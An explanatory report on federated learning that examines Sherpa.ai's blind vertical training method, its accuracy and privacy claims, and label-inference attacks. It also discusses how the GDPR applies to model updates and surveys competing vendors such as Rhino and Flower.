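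The company has published some evidence on differential privacy, mainly the 2020 house-price experiment. Its open-source framework from that year also included a privacy filter, which tracks use of the privacy budget and stops the process before the budget runs out. The 2026 language-model benchmark tested no defences and excluded differential privacy, secure aggregation, trusted hardware and cryptographic protocols from its scope.

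Two features of that benchmark would have made an attack harder anyway. Each update covered a full pass over a node's data in small batches, which makes gradient inversion difficult. The training also rewarded the models only for giving the right answer letter, so it did little to make them memorise the questions. A bank that fine-tuned a model to write letters to customers would lose the second advantage, because the model would be learning to reproduce the private text itself.

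## Combining different records on the same people with few messages

Sherpa.ai's collagen and language-model studies used horizontal federated learning. In October 2025 the company published a method for vertical federated learning, in which nodes such as a bank and an insurer hold different information about the same people. Acero, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) report in *The Sherpa.ai Blind Vertical Federated Learning Paradigm* that the method cuts the number of messages by about 99% with little loss of accuracy. Some press reports took this to mean 99% less data, but the remaining messages are much larger than the ones they replace.

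### Matching the records

Before vertical training can start, the nodes must find the people they have in common and put those people's records in the same order. Row 501 at the bank and row 501 at the insurer must describe the same customer, or the model will train on one person's overdrafts paired with another person's claims.

This is easiest when both companies hold a shared identifier, such as a national identity number. They could run each number through a hash function, which turns it into a code that nobody can directly reverse, and compare the codes. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) rates this approach as not safe enough. A Spanish identity number, for example, has eight digits and a check letter calculated from them, so a company could hash all 100 million possibilities and look up every code it received. Private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol, avoids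 this problem by letting the companies learn only which numbers they have in common.

Without a shared identifier, the nodes have to compare names, addresses and dates of birth, which often contain errors. In *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (2017), Hardy, Henecka and colleagues cut these details into short overlapping fragments and hash each fragment to a position in a long string of bits. GARCIA and the misspelling GARSIA share three of their five two-letter fragments, so their bit strings are similar. A third party receives only the bit strings and pairs up the closest ones. An attacker may still be able to recover the names if the nodes use poor settings or hash too few details. According to *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022), few practical protocols can match inexact records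 without revealing some private data.

Even a perfect protocol reveals that a person appears in both datasets. Hardy and colleagues point out that if an insurer's customer appears in a dataset of patients with a certain disease, the match reveals the diagnosis before any training begins.

Acero and colleagues assume that the nodes have already matched their records, and they do not count the messages needed for matching. Standard vertical training needs the same step, so the omission does not favour their method.

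### Standard vertical training

The nodes then train in rounds, each covering one batch of shared records:

1. Each node runs its own model on its own columns and sends the outputs to the server.
2. The server joins the outputs for each person into one list of numbers, which is the input to its own model.
3. The server, which has the labels, calculates the loss and updates its model. It also calculates how the loss would change if each node's output changed, and sends this gradient back to the node.
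4. Each node combines the gradient with its own data to update its model.

Suppose the bank's model multiplies the number of months a customer has been overdrawn by a weight of 0.5. For a customer overdrawn for 3 months, it sends 1.5 to the server. The insurer sends 0.5, and the server adds the two to predict 2.0. The correct answer is 1 and the loss is the squared error, so the gradient for either output is 2 × (2.0 − 1) = 2. The bank multiplies this by the customer's 3 months to get 6, the gradient for its weight. With a step size of 0.01, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.44. The server has to calculate the 2 because the bank doesn't have the label, but it leaves the 6 to the bank because that calculation requires the customer's record, which the server doesn't have.

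The gradients can reveal the labels. In this example, the bank can tell from a positive gradient that the prediction was too high. In *LEA*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain that a node that sees the gradient for each record can recover the labels with up to 100% accuracy when the server only adds up the outputs and applies a fixed function.

Every batch requires a message from each node and a reply, so the total is at least

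messages = 2 × batches × nodes × passes over the data

With 7 nodes, 1,000 batches and 10 passes, that comes to 140,000 messages. The nodes also have to stay online together, and a slow one can hold up the rest.

### The blind method

Acero and colleagues avoid the repeated exchanges by giving each node substitute answers to train on:

1. The server makes up a synthetic label for every record at every node, and sends each node its labels.
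2. Each node trains its model alone, to predict the synthetic labels from its own columns.
3. When it has finished, it runs the model on all its records and sends the outputs to the server.
4. The server joins the outputs and trains its own model on them, using the real labels.

Each node receives one message and sends one, so the total is 2 × nodes, however long the training lasts.

The server takes the synthetic labels from a secret table. If the table had only one label per class, such as 1.3 for customers who repaid their loans and −0.7 for those who defaulted, an insurer that received the labels would see two groups. It could then label everyone if it knew whether one customer in each group had defaulted. The server therefore keeps several synthetic labels for each class and picks one at random for each record. Acero and colleagues call the number of labels per class the privacy multiplier,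 Q. With two classes and Q = 4, there are eight labels.

The blind method also lets each node use any model, including random forests and other models built from decision trees. Standard vertical training rules these out because each node's model must be able to use the gradients it receives.

Others had already trained vertical models with few messages. In *Practical Vertical Federated Learning with Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Wu, Li and He, 2022), each node learns to summarise its records without labels and sends the summaries in a single message. The method in *Communication-Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Limited Overlapping Samples* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) needs three messages per node. Acero and colleagues cite neither paper and do not compare their method with either.

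### The digit test

The main experiment used 280,000 images of handwritten digits, with 240,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. The researchers cut every image into seven vertical strips and gave one strip position to each of seven simulated nodes. The server held the labels. The accuracies are averages over 20 runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Single-site | 0.31 | none |
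| Centralised | 0.97 | none |
| Standard vertical | 0.96 | 19,698 |
| Blind | 0.95 | 14 |

The blind method therefore misread about 2,000 test images, and standard training about 1,600. That is a small loss of accuracy for removing 99.9% of the messages. The single-site score is low partly because of the design, since a seventh of a digit is hard to read. Acero and colleagues say they chose seven nodes to make the gap between single-site and centralised training large enough.

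### Fewer messages, but not much less data

In each pass of standard training, a node sends one output per record and receives one gradient of the same length. In the blind method, it receives one synthetic label per record and sends one output, also of the same length. The blind method therefore transfers about as much data in total as a single pass of standard training, so the saving depends on how many passes standard training would have needed. If it needed 100, the blind method would transfer about 99% less data.

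Acero and colleagues do not report the number of passes, but it can be estimated from their message count. Dividing 19,698 messages by 2 × 7 gives 1,407 batches. At their reported batch size of 128, a full pass over 240,000 images would take 1,875 batches and 26,250 messages, so the standard model must have trained on fewer images.

Two combinations give exactly 1,407 batches: one pass over 180,000 images (three quarters of the training set) or three passes over 60,000. The blind method would have sent as much data as standard training with one pass, and a third as much with three.

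If each output were ten four-byte numbers, a standard message would be about 5 kilobytes. With 180,000 images, the blind method would replace 1,407 such messages from each node with a single 7.2-megabyte message.

Fewer messages still save waiting time. If a message and its reply take a tenth of a second, 1,407 exchanges add less than two and a half minutes, since the nodes can communicate in parallel. That delay hardly matters to two companies with ordinary internet connections, but waiting time matters more where connections are slow or often fail. Wu and colleagues give the example of ships that communicate by satellite. Acero and colleagues also list savings in computing time, cost and carbon emissions, but they ran the digit test on one desktop computer and report no measurements of these savings.

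The saving applies only to training, because a vertical model still needs every node for each prediction.

### The credit-default test

For what they call a real-world case study, Acero and colleagues used 2005 records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The model had to predict which customers would default the next month, and 22% did. The researchers split the 23 columns of data between a "bank", which got ten columns and the labels showing who defaulted, and an "insurer", which got the other 13. They set aside a fifth of the customers for testing and treated three quarters of the rest, or 18,000 people, as customers of both companies.

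The table includes the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. The ensemble combines a random forest, another tree-based model and a neural network.

| Training | Model | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank alone | Ensemble | 0.703 | 0.334 |
| Centralised | Ensemble | 0.792 | 0.482 |
| Standard vertical | Neural network | 0.790 | 0.478 |
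| Blind | Ensemble | 0.790 | 0.476 |
| Blind | Neural network | 0.766 | 0.534 |

With the ensemble, the blind method matched standard training. When both used a neural network, the blind method's AUC was 0.024 lower, more than a quarter of the 0.087 that standard training had gained over the bank alone. Its F1 score was higher, but F1, unlike AUC, depends on the cutoff above which the model predicts a default. The F1 score was also higher than centralised training's, so the difference is most likely due to a better-placed cutoff.

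Being able to use an ensemble made up for the loss in this test, which supports the practical case for the method. But the comparison with the bank alone means little, because the same card issuer collected all the data. The researchers gave the "insurer" the customers' credit limits, four latest bills and repayment status in the three latest months, which a real bank would have for its own cards. The test therefore measures how much a bank's model improves when the bank's own best data is restored, and cannot show whether an insurer's records would help.

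Acero and colleagues report 6,756 messages for standard training and 6 for the blind method. Their formula gives 4 for two nodes, so they may have counted the bank's server as a third participant. With batches of 32, three passes over the 18,000 shared customers would take exactly 6,756 messages with two nodes, as would two passes with three nodes. In either case, the amount of data fell to between a third and a half of what standard training sent, which is far less than a 99% reduction. Acero and colleagues call standard training unfeasible in practice because of the communication it requires, but a bank and an insurer could easily exchange 6,756 small messages.

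### What the accuracy theorem covers

Acero and colleagues also present a theorem to show that their method can classify as well as a centralised model. The theorem covers neural ODEs, a continuous version of neural networks in which each input follows a smooth path to its output. These paths never meet, so different inputs produce different outputs. If no two people have identical records, the server therefore receives a different list of numbers for each person, and a sufficiently flexible server model can label every person correctly.

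The theorem covers only the people in the training data. The same proof would work even if the labels were random, in which case the model would memorise them and be useless for anyone new. The evidence that the method works on new cases comes from the experiments. The theorem also does not apply to the ensemble, which had the higher AUC of the two blind models in the credit test, because the proof requires neural ODEs.

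Acero and colleagues note that the theorem holds even if the nodes do no training. In this simpler version, which they call Light VFL, each node sends the outputs of an untrained model, and the server does all the learning. It takes only one message per node and needs no synthetic labels. They argue that training the nodes makes the server's task easier, which is plausible, but they report no accuracy for Light VFL, so readers cannot tell how much the synthetic labels contributed to the 0.95 in the digit test.

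### What the security theorem covers

Acero and colleagues also consider whether a server could work out a node's records from the outputs the node sends. They define a node as secure if at least two different datasets could have produced those outputs, and they prove that every node meets this definition because the server does not know the parameters of the node's model.

Suppose a hospital contributes one fact about each of 1,000 patients, whether they have HIV. Its model turns "yes" into one number and "no" into another. The server receives one number for 970 patients and the other for 30, which could mean that either the 30 or the 970 have HIV. The hospital's data is therefore secure under the definition, even though anyone could guess that the 30 have HIV, and knowing one patient's status would confirm the guess for all 1,000.

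The definition is based on how many datasets remain possible, not on how likely each one is. Differential privacy is much stronger because it limits how far one person's record can shift the probability of any result. The blind method does not add differential privacy to the outputs.

The proof also allows the node's model to have any parameters, but the server issued the synthetic labels, so its operator knows what the model was trained to predict and can rule out datasets that would require implausible parameters. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), a literature review by Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik, warns that node outputs in vertical training contain considerable information that the label holder can use to recover raw data. The blind method reduces the opportunities for this because the server sees each person's output once instead of once per pass. Acero and colleagues argue that models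 with more layers also make recovery harder, but they did not test any attacks.

### Labels that teach and labels that hide

Each node's model has to learn something about the real classes from the synthetic labels without the node discovering those classes. These aims conflict because the trained model is on the node's own computer, where the node can examine it.

About 4,000 of the 18,000 shared customers in the credit test defaulted. With Q = 4 and a random choice among the labels, each of the four labels for defaulters would go to about 1,000 people, and each of the four for other customers to about 3,500. The insurer could identify the defaulters just by counting how often each label appears. The server could hide this difference in frequency by using more labels for the larger class, but the insurer could still compare the customers behind each label, since labels for the same class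 go to people with similar payment histories.

Acero and colleagues acknowledge that a node may know some real labels, and could then work out the real label of everyone else with the same synthetic label. They propose giving every record a different synthetic label, which they say fully neutralises these attacks. This would prevent counting, but if the synthetic labels for each class lie close together, the node can still see the groups.

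The server could instead scatter the labels widely, say around an average of 3.5 for customers who repaid and 5.5 for defaulters, so that a single label reveals little. But a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average label for people with similar records. The insurer's model would give outputs near 3.5 for customers who look safe and nearer 5.5 for those who look risky, so the insurer would obtain a default-risk score that it could not have built without the bank. This score is less revealing than the actual labels, and only as accurate as the insurer's own data allows. The server could prevent this by giving both classes the same average, but then the model would produce the same output for everyone.

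He, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *LabObf*, ran into the same problem with an earlier scheme that also replaces each label with several substitutes. In one example, one class gets 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the other gets 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Both sets average 0.475. To make such labels learnable, they give each party an extra column of random numbers, and the sum of a record's two random numbers determines which substitute it gets. They found that substitutes give almost no protection if those of the two classes do not interleave, and that too many substitutes make the task harder to learn. They recommend two per class. In their tests with two classes, the scheme reduced an attacker's success nearly to the level of guessing.

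Sun and colleagues' method requires nodes to infer the label groups. The server sends gradients once, and each node sorts them into clusters, which it uses as temporary labels for its own training. This works because records of the same class tend to have gradients that point the same way. Wu and colleagues avoid the conflict by training the nodes towards random targets unrelated to the labels. Their paper also includes a version with differential privacy for the finished model, though it assumes the nodes trust the party with the labels.

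*KDk* (2024) describes an attack on standard vertical training that used known labels for only 0.08% of the training records, which would be about 14 of the 18,000 customers. Another attack on standard vertical training, by Jiang and colleagues, needs no known labels. The node clusters its own data, tries different ways of assigning labels to the clusters, and checks which assignment best reproduces the gradients it received in the first round. The blind method would stop this attack because the server sends no gradients.

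But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, found that the nodes' models normally carry little information about the labels. Several known attacks succeeded mainly because the records already fell into groups that matched the labels, and failed when the researchers changed the task to break that match. Moving three layers of the network from the nodes to the server made the attacks no more successful than guessing. The blind method instead trains each node's whole model on substitutes for the labels, so it may leave more label information with the nodes than standard training does.

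Acero and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of accuracy, which they suggest may come from splitting each class into artificial groups. They also say that a higher Q strengthens privacy but may slow training or make its results less consistent. They do not report the Q they used in either experiment, or whether every record had a different label, so readers cannot tell how much label privacy the digit test provided at 0.95 accuracy.

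### A cryptographic alternative

Visa's three-server system, which Jin and colleagues published in 2026, also has a version in which the nodes upload only once. Each node runs a model pretrained on public data, without changing it, and sends the outputs to the servers as random-looking fragments. The label holder sends the labels to the servers the same way, so the other nodes don't receive them in any form.

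Jin and colleagues prove that if all three servers follow the protocol and no two collude, the fragments one server receives reveal nothing about the data beyond what that server was meant to have. They also tested the finished model's differential privacy. With ε = 8, a loose limit, an attack that tried to identify training records in a set of everyday photographs scored at most 0.52, where guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored 0.68 against an unprotected model.

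This protection greatly reduces accuracy. On images of handwritten letters split between two nodes, an unprotected model reached 94%, while the best single-upload version reached 82% with ε = 8 and 79% with ε = 1. These scores are not directly comparable with Sherpa.ai's scores on digits, because there are 26 letters and only ten digits.

The servers also exchange a lot of data. A single batch of 128 letters required about 1.2 gigabytes of traffic between them and took 32 seconds on a simulated local network. At that rate, one pass over 100,000 records would take about seven hours and transfer more than 900 gigabytes. The nodes also need a suitable public model to start from, which is much easier to find for photographs than for a bank's account records.

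## Whether federated learning satisfies data protection law

In all of Sherpa.ai's methods, horizontal and vertical, the raw records stay with the organisations that hold them. The company states on its *Privacy-Preserving Platform* page that data is never shared, and "therefore compliance with regulations like GDPR, HIPAA HITECH or CCPA is ensured". The GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, HIPAA and HITECH are US health privacy laws, and the CCPA is California's consumer privacy law.

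Keeping data where it is does not by itself satisfy these laws, because they cover more than sharing. HIPAA also limits what a hospital may do with patient records internally, and the CCPA gives consumers rights over data a company has collected but not shared. The GDPR applies to almost anything an organisation does with personal data, meaning information about a person who is or could be identified. It therefore covers training a model on that data, even if nothing leaves the organisation.

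### What the regulators wrote

In June 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency published a *TechDispatch* paper on federated learning. Sherpa.ai responded with a page titled *EDPS Highlights Federated Learning as a Privacy Game-Changer*, which calls the paper "an important endorsement" and promises "full GDPR compliance" because data stays local. Calling the paper an endorsement overstates its status, since its last page describes it as a factual account of an emerging technology that implies no policy position of the EDPS.

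The regulators do see advantages in federated learning. Sending parameters instead of a dataset helps with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should use no more personal data than they need. Each organisation controls who sees its records, so others have less opportunity to reuse them. Because there is no central store, a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone in the training data. The regulators expect federated learning to help most with sensitive data such as health records, where it makes a project easier to justify as proportionate.

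According to a footnote, the first advantage is limited because federated learning reduces what each organisation sends, but not how much personal data it uses in its own training.

The regulators also list risks other than leaks from model updates. No one can compare the nodes' records with one another, so errors and bias are harder to find. The server can collect statistics about each node's data, but that means sharing more information. Attackers can also target any node, and the least secure one can endanger the rest. Local models are more likely than the combined one to reveal what a node trained on. The regulators therefore want organisations to assess the models exchanged during training, which centralised training doesn't produce, as well as the finished one.

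Regulators make a good case for treating federated learning as strong data minimisation, but they also write that decentralised training does not exempt anyone from data protection law. These positions are compatible because many GDPR requirements depend on whether a project is necessary, proportionate and secure, and federated learning helps an organisation make a stronger case that its project is.

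### Local training needs a legal basis

A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' scans is processing personal data, so it needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds, such as consent or a task in the public interest. The GDPR also prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research under a law that protects patients. Because the hospital collected the scans to treat people, it must also check that training is compatible with that purpose. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible if suitable safeguards are in place.

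Companies often rely on another of the six grounds, legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national regulators agree on common guidance, sets out how regulators should assess this ground for AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that people's rights do not outweigh it.

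Federated learning is relevant mainly to the second step, which a company fails if a less intrusive method would work just as well. Banks that wanted to pool their customer records would therefore have to explain why federated training was not good enough, which could be difficult because it usually loses little accuracy.

The same test can count against joining a federation. In a study of clinical notes, Cao and colleagues found that averaging barely improved a site's results on its own notes once each site had trained for long enough. An organisation in that position would need another reason to exchange updates, such as better results on data from elsewhere.

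In the third step, an organisation can cite safeguards that reduce the effect on people, but the EDPB does not count measures that the GDPR already requires. The GDPR requires data minimisation and data protection by design, so a company cannot assume that federated learning will count as an additional safeguard.

### When an update or a model is personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if model updates were always anonymous, Sherpa.ai's claim would hold for everything after local training. In their paper, the regulators leave whether updates are anonymous to a case-by-case assessment. They consider updates less risky than full datasets, and expect that in most cases it will be impossible to reconstruct training data from them, and that otherwise only a fraction will be recovered.

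Under the EDPB's opinion, a finished model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in the training data is insignificant, both by extracting it directly from the model and by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. The test covers any means that the organisation or someone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to reproduce someone's data, such as one tuned to imitate a person's voice, can never be anonymous.

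The EDPB expects an organisation that claims anonymity to have evidence. This could include the privacy techniques used in training, the ratio of training data to parameters, and tests against known attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attack tested. A regulator can find a breach based on inadequate documentation alone. Sherpa.ai's three main studies report no tests against such attacks, so a customer could not use them to show that its own updates are anonymous.

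The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give a more detailed test. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Data counts as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific and meaningful about them. If the data fails any of these criteria, the organisation has to investigate further.

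One of the EDPB's examples shows how totals can fail. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six of them, and that the five in one team earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both figures can work out the sixth engineer's salary:

550,000 − 480,000 = €70,000

In a federation with only two nodes, each can recover the other's update by the same kind of subtraction, though getting from an update to a patient's record would take further work.

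The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference depends on someone's data by comparing the results of running the same process on the original dataset and on a copy without that person, say John Smith. If an attacker can infer John's illness equally well from both results, the inference comes from general patterns and does not make the released result personal data about him. If the attacker can infer it only from the result that includes his data, that result relates to him.

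Differential privacy limits how much a model can differ depending on whether one person's data was used to train it, so an organisation that trains with a small ε has a strong argument on this point. But the GDPR does not specify how small ε must be, and the organisation would still have to justify its choice.

Anonymity has to hold for everyone in the dataset. If an attack can identify even one unusual patient with enough confidence, the data is not anonymous, which is a serious obstacle for studies of rare diseases. The EDPB also warns that re-identification gets easier over time and that AI agents are likely to reduce the effort it takes. An update that is anonymous today may not be in five years, which is a good reason to delete updates from the server after averaging them.

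### Whose view counts

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The main authority is *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P), which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from shareholders and creditors affected when it put Banco Popular through resolution, a procedure used in place of ordinary insolvency. It gave some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data.

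Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* reports that the court rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data always remains personal, even for a recipient who cannot tell whose it is. But the SRB still lost on the duty to inform. According to eucrim, the court held that this duty depends on the position of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

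This reasoning applies well to federated learning. A hospital may be able to trace an update to particular patients because it has their records, while the recipient cannot. The update would then be anonymous for the recipient, but the hospital would still have to tell patients who would receive it.

The EDPB's draft makes an important exception for service providers. An organisation that processes data on another's behalf has to adopt its client's view of whether the data is personal. For a federation, that would mean:

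| Who receives the updates | Whose ability to identify people counts |
|---|---|
| An independent research institute using them for its own purposes | The institute's |
| A vendor running the server on the hospitals' instructions | The hospitals' |
| Another hospital in the federation | That hospital's |

Therefore, if Sherpa.ai runs the server for a group of hospitals, it cannot treat the updates as anonymous just because it has no patient files. When the updates are personal data for the hospitals, they are also personal data for Sherpa.ai, which has a processor's duties, including security and a written contract. Recipients in the other two rows also have to consider whether they might pass the updates to someone who could identify the patients. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition.

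### A definition that may still change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Information would be personal for an organisation only if the organisation could identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. That would have given recipients of model updates firmer grounds for treating the updates as anonymous.

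The member states kept the existing definition instead of accepting the new one, and added wording on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU announced this negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until the two agree on a change, the current definition applies, as the court interpreted it in EDPS v SRB.

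The Council's position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes". If that part becomes law, it could matter more to companies like Sherpa.ai than the definition, because it would make centralised training easier to justify, weakening one of the reasons to choose federated learning.

### Who is responsible when several nodes train together

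The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor acts on a controller's instructions. When several organisations make those decisions together, they are joint controllers and must agree who handles each duty, such as informing people and answering their requests.

The organisations in a federation usually choose the model, its purpose and the training procedure together, so they will often be joint controllers for at least part of the work. This can be true even if each keeps its records separate, because the Court of Justice has held, in a judgment the EDPB cites, that an organisation can be a joint controller of data it cannot access. A hospital in Lyon could therefore share responsibility for training on the records of patients in Madrid, even though it cannot see them.

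A vendor that only supplies software for customers to run themselves is normally neither controller nor processor. It becomes a processor if it runs the server for them, and a controller if it uses their updates to improve its own products. The EDPB wants the participants to settle these roles before processing starts.

One participant's mistake can also affect the others. Suppose a hospital trained on records without a legal basis and the shared model retains personal data from them. In the EDPB's view, another organisation should make an appropriate check that the model was not developed unlawfully before using it. This is harder in a federation because no participant can inspect the others' data. If the model is anonymous, however, the hospital's breach should not affect the model's later use.

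### Erasing someone after training

People can ask an organisation to erase their data in certain circumstances, for example if they withdraw the consent it relied on or if it used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include research that erasure would seriously impair. A hospital can easily delete a record from its files, but that doesn't undo the model's training on it, and every node may have a copy of the model.

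If the model is anonymous, a person's erasure request does not apply to it. Otherwise, the participants may need to remove the influence of that person's data from the model or retrain it. If the training was unlawful, regulators can order an organisation to delete part of the dataset, all of it or, if proportionate, the model itself. The EDPB says regulators should consider retraining as a possible remedy before ordering a model's deletion. It also suggests letting people report personal data that appears in a model's output, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try to remove the data from the model.

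Retraining a federated model requires the other nodes to cooperate. The research institute Fraunhofer ISST and Fujitsu Research have developed a method for companies that leave a joint project. According to EuropaWire's *Tag Archives*, the method rewinds the training to an earlier point. How much work this saves presumably depends on when the departing company joined. If it joined in round 41 of 60, the others could return to round 40 and repeat 20 rounds without it, but if it took part from the start, they would have to repeat all 60. The same problem arises when a hospital has used a patient's scans in every round.

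A federation can prepare by keeping earlier versions of the model and agreeing on who pays for retraining. But those versions may contain personal data, so storing them creates another risk to assess.

### A hospital sending updates to the United States

Suppose a hospital in Madrid trains an image model with the NIH, much as University College London did in the collagen study. It would need a legal ground and an exception for health data before its first round of local training. It would probably also need an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing such as large-scale use of health data.

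The NIH would use the updates for its own research, so whether they are personal data for the NIH depends on its ability to identify patients. With only two nodes, it can isolate the hospital's update. A claim of anonymity might succeed if that update came from thousands of patients and the hospital had added noise. The claim would be much weaker with 27 training images, as at University College London, and knowing that a patient's image was among them could by itself reveal a diagnosis. Sweden's regulator was similarly cautious about the heart-failure pilot that Valadi and colleagues describe.

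If the updates are personal data, the GDPR's rules on transfers outside the EU apply. The simplest basis for a transfer is a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately. The United Kingdom has such a decision. The American decision covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme, which federal agencies such as the NIH cannot join. The hospital would need another basis, such as the Commission's standard contract clauses or an arrangement between public bodies. US federal agencies have been reluctant to sign the standard clauses, partly because doing so would subject them to European courts.

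EDPS v SRB does not settle whether these rules apply when an update is personal for the hospital but anonymous for the NIH. The court looked at the duty to inform, and its reasoning favours judging whether data is personal from the sender's point of view. A careful hospital would therefore treat the update as a transfer of personal data unless it could show that the update was anonymous for both sides. It would also have to consider access by American authorities, which is related to the CLOUD Act but is a separate question.

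The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will give researchers another way to access health data. From March 2029, they will be able to apply for permits to use many kinds of health data held across the EU, including to train algorithms. They will have to work in secure computing environments and may take out only non-personal data. Patients will be able to opt out.

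Those rules partly suit federated learning, which trains models where the data is held. But a model update could leave the secure environment only if it was non-personal. Researchers would face the same question about anonymity as under the GDPR, but could not export a personal update under a transfer contract. The regulation also allows hospitals to arrange access by contract instead, so the Madrid hospital could still work directly with the NIH under the GDPR.

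### Two banks training a fraud model

Two Spanish banks that train a fraud model together avoid the transfer problem if they also keep the server in the EU. Their most likely legal ground is legitimate interest, which the EDPB says may cover a system for detecting fraudulent behaviour. The banks still have to show that the processing is necessary and that their customers' interests and rights don't override their own interest. Financial data reveals a great deal about people's private lives, which weakens the banks' case, and customers may expect their own bank to look for fraud but not expect a competitor to benefit from their transactions.

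The argument for minimisation is strongest here. Each bank would learn from the other's fraud cases without seeing the payments of the other's customers, and a breach at one would not expose the other's transaction records. A regulator might well accept this project but reject one that pooled the same records.

The finished model would flag payments by people outside its training data, but this does not make the model personal data about the people whose records trained it. In a similar example from the EDPB, a bank uses patterns in anonymised loan records to assess a new applicant. The inference is about the applicant, and the old records can remain anonymous.

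The banks would also have to tell customers about the training. If the updates are personal data for the bank sending them, it would have to name the recipients or at least say what kind of organisation they are. Customers could object for reasons relating to their own situation. Records of confirmed fraud may also count as data about criminal offences, which private companies can process only where the law authorises it.

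Federated learning does not resolve the legal questions that arise when the model is used. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions may apply if a fraud score leads to a blocked account without meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Vertical training would put the banks in a much weaker legal position. They would first have to match the customers they share, then exchange outputs for each one. Both banks know who these customers are, so each output is personal data for both. Sherpa.ai's blind method reduces the number of messages but still sends an output for every customer. The banks would therefore need a legal basis for disclosing personal data to each other, even though the original records never left either bank.

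## Other companies and deployments of federated learning

After lawyers approve a federated project, the participants still need software that someone must install and maintain at every site. Sherpa.ai, which raised $18 million for this business in July 2026, competes with other start-ups, free software and methods that don't use federated learning.

### Rhino Federated Computing

Rhino is the rival most like Sherpa.ai, and also sells to hospitals, drug companies and banks. In May 2025 Rhino Federated Computing (2025) announced a $15 million round, led by the investment firm AlleyCorp, that brought its total funding to more than $30 million. Ittai Dayan, who had led AI development at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, founded the company in 2020 with Yuval Baror, a software entrepreneur. Rhino has its headquarters in Boston and its research centre in Tel Aviv.

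When Rhino announced the round, it named three projects it said its platform was already running: the FAITE drug consortium, a data system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, and a fraud-prevention project with Google and Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. At least two were at an early stage. The FAITE Consortium (2025), a group of drug and technology companies that want to predict the properties of biologics (drugs made from proteins and other products of living cells), did not announce its pilot until six months later. The Swift project was a trial on artificial payments.

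Carahsoft, a reseller, says on its page *Reduce the time to cross-site data collaborations with Rhino Health* that more than 50 hospitals use Rhino's software. That figure covers data cleaning and statistics as well as model training, so the number of hospitals training models together is probably lower.

In October 2026, Rhino added Trusted Integrations and Workflows to its platform. Trusted Integrations connects the program at each site to systems the customer already has, such as databases and hospital record servers. Each connection carries only what the customer has approved and closes when the code that needs it stops running. With Workflows, a team builds a sequence of steps once and runs it at every site, so a hospital network can add a member without rebuilding the sequence. The software also logs what ran at each site.

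In IT Business Net's *Rhino Propels Federated AI into the Enterprise Tech Stack* (2026), Rhino explains why it thinks customers need these tools. A pilot, it says, involves one team, one dataset and handwritten scripts, and programmes stall at that stage when every new connection needs custom work and an exception from the security department. Rhino sells a product meant to fix this, but a federated-learning company has little reason to invent stalled projects.

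Rhino also argues that research has settled whether AI can run on data that cannot move, citing more than 13-fold growth in published work on federated learning since 2020. The number of papers is weak evidence for this claim because most of the medical papers describe simulations.

### Free software, and what vendors add to it

Basic software for federated learning is available for free. Flower Labs, the company behind the FlowerTune benchmark, maintains a widely used open-source framework and raised $20 million in a 2024 round led by the investment firm Felicis. In February 2025 Rhino Federated Computing (2025) announced a partnership that lets customers use Flower on its platform. Red Hat's *Scaling enterprise federated AI with Flower and Open Cluster Management* describes how large organisations can run Flower with commercial support. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers another free framework,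 FLARE.

Sherpa.ai cannot charge much for federated averaging itself, because anyone can download it. Customers pay for help with installation, security reviews, agreements between the participants, and any methods that the free frameworks lack. The Berlin company Apheris, which specialises in drug discovery, follows this model and built its product on the free framework FLARE.

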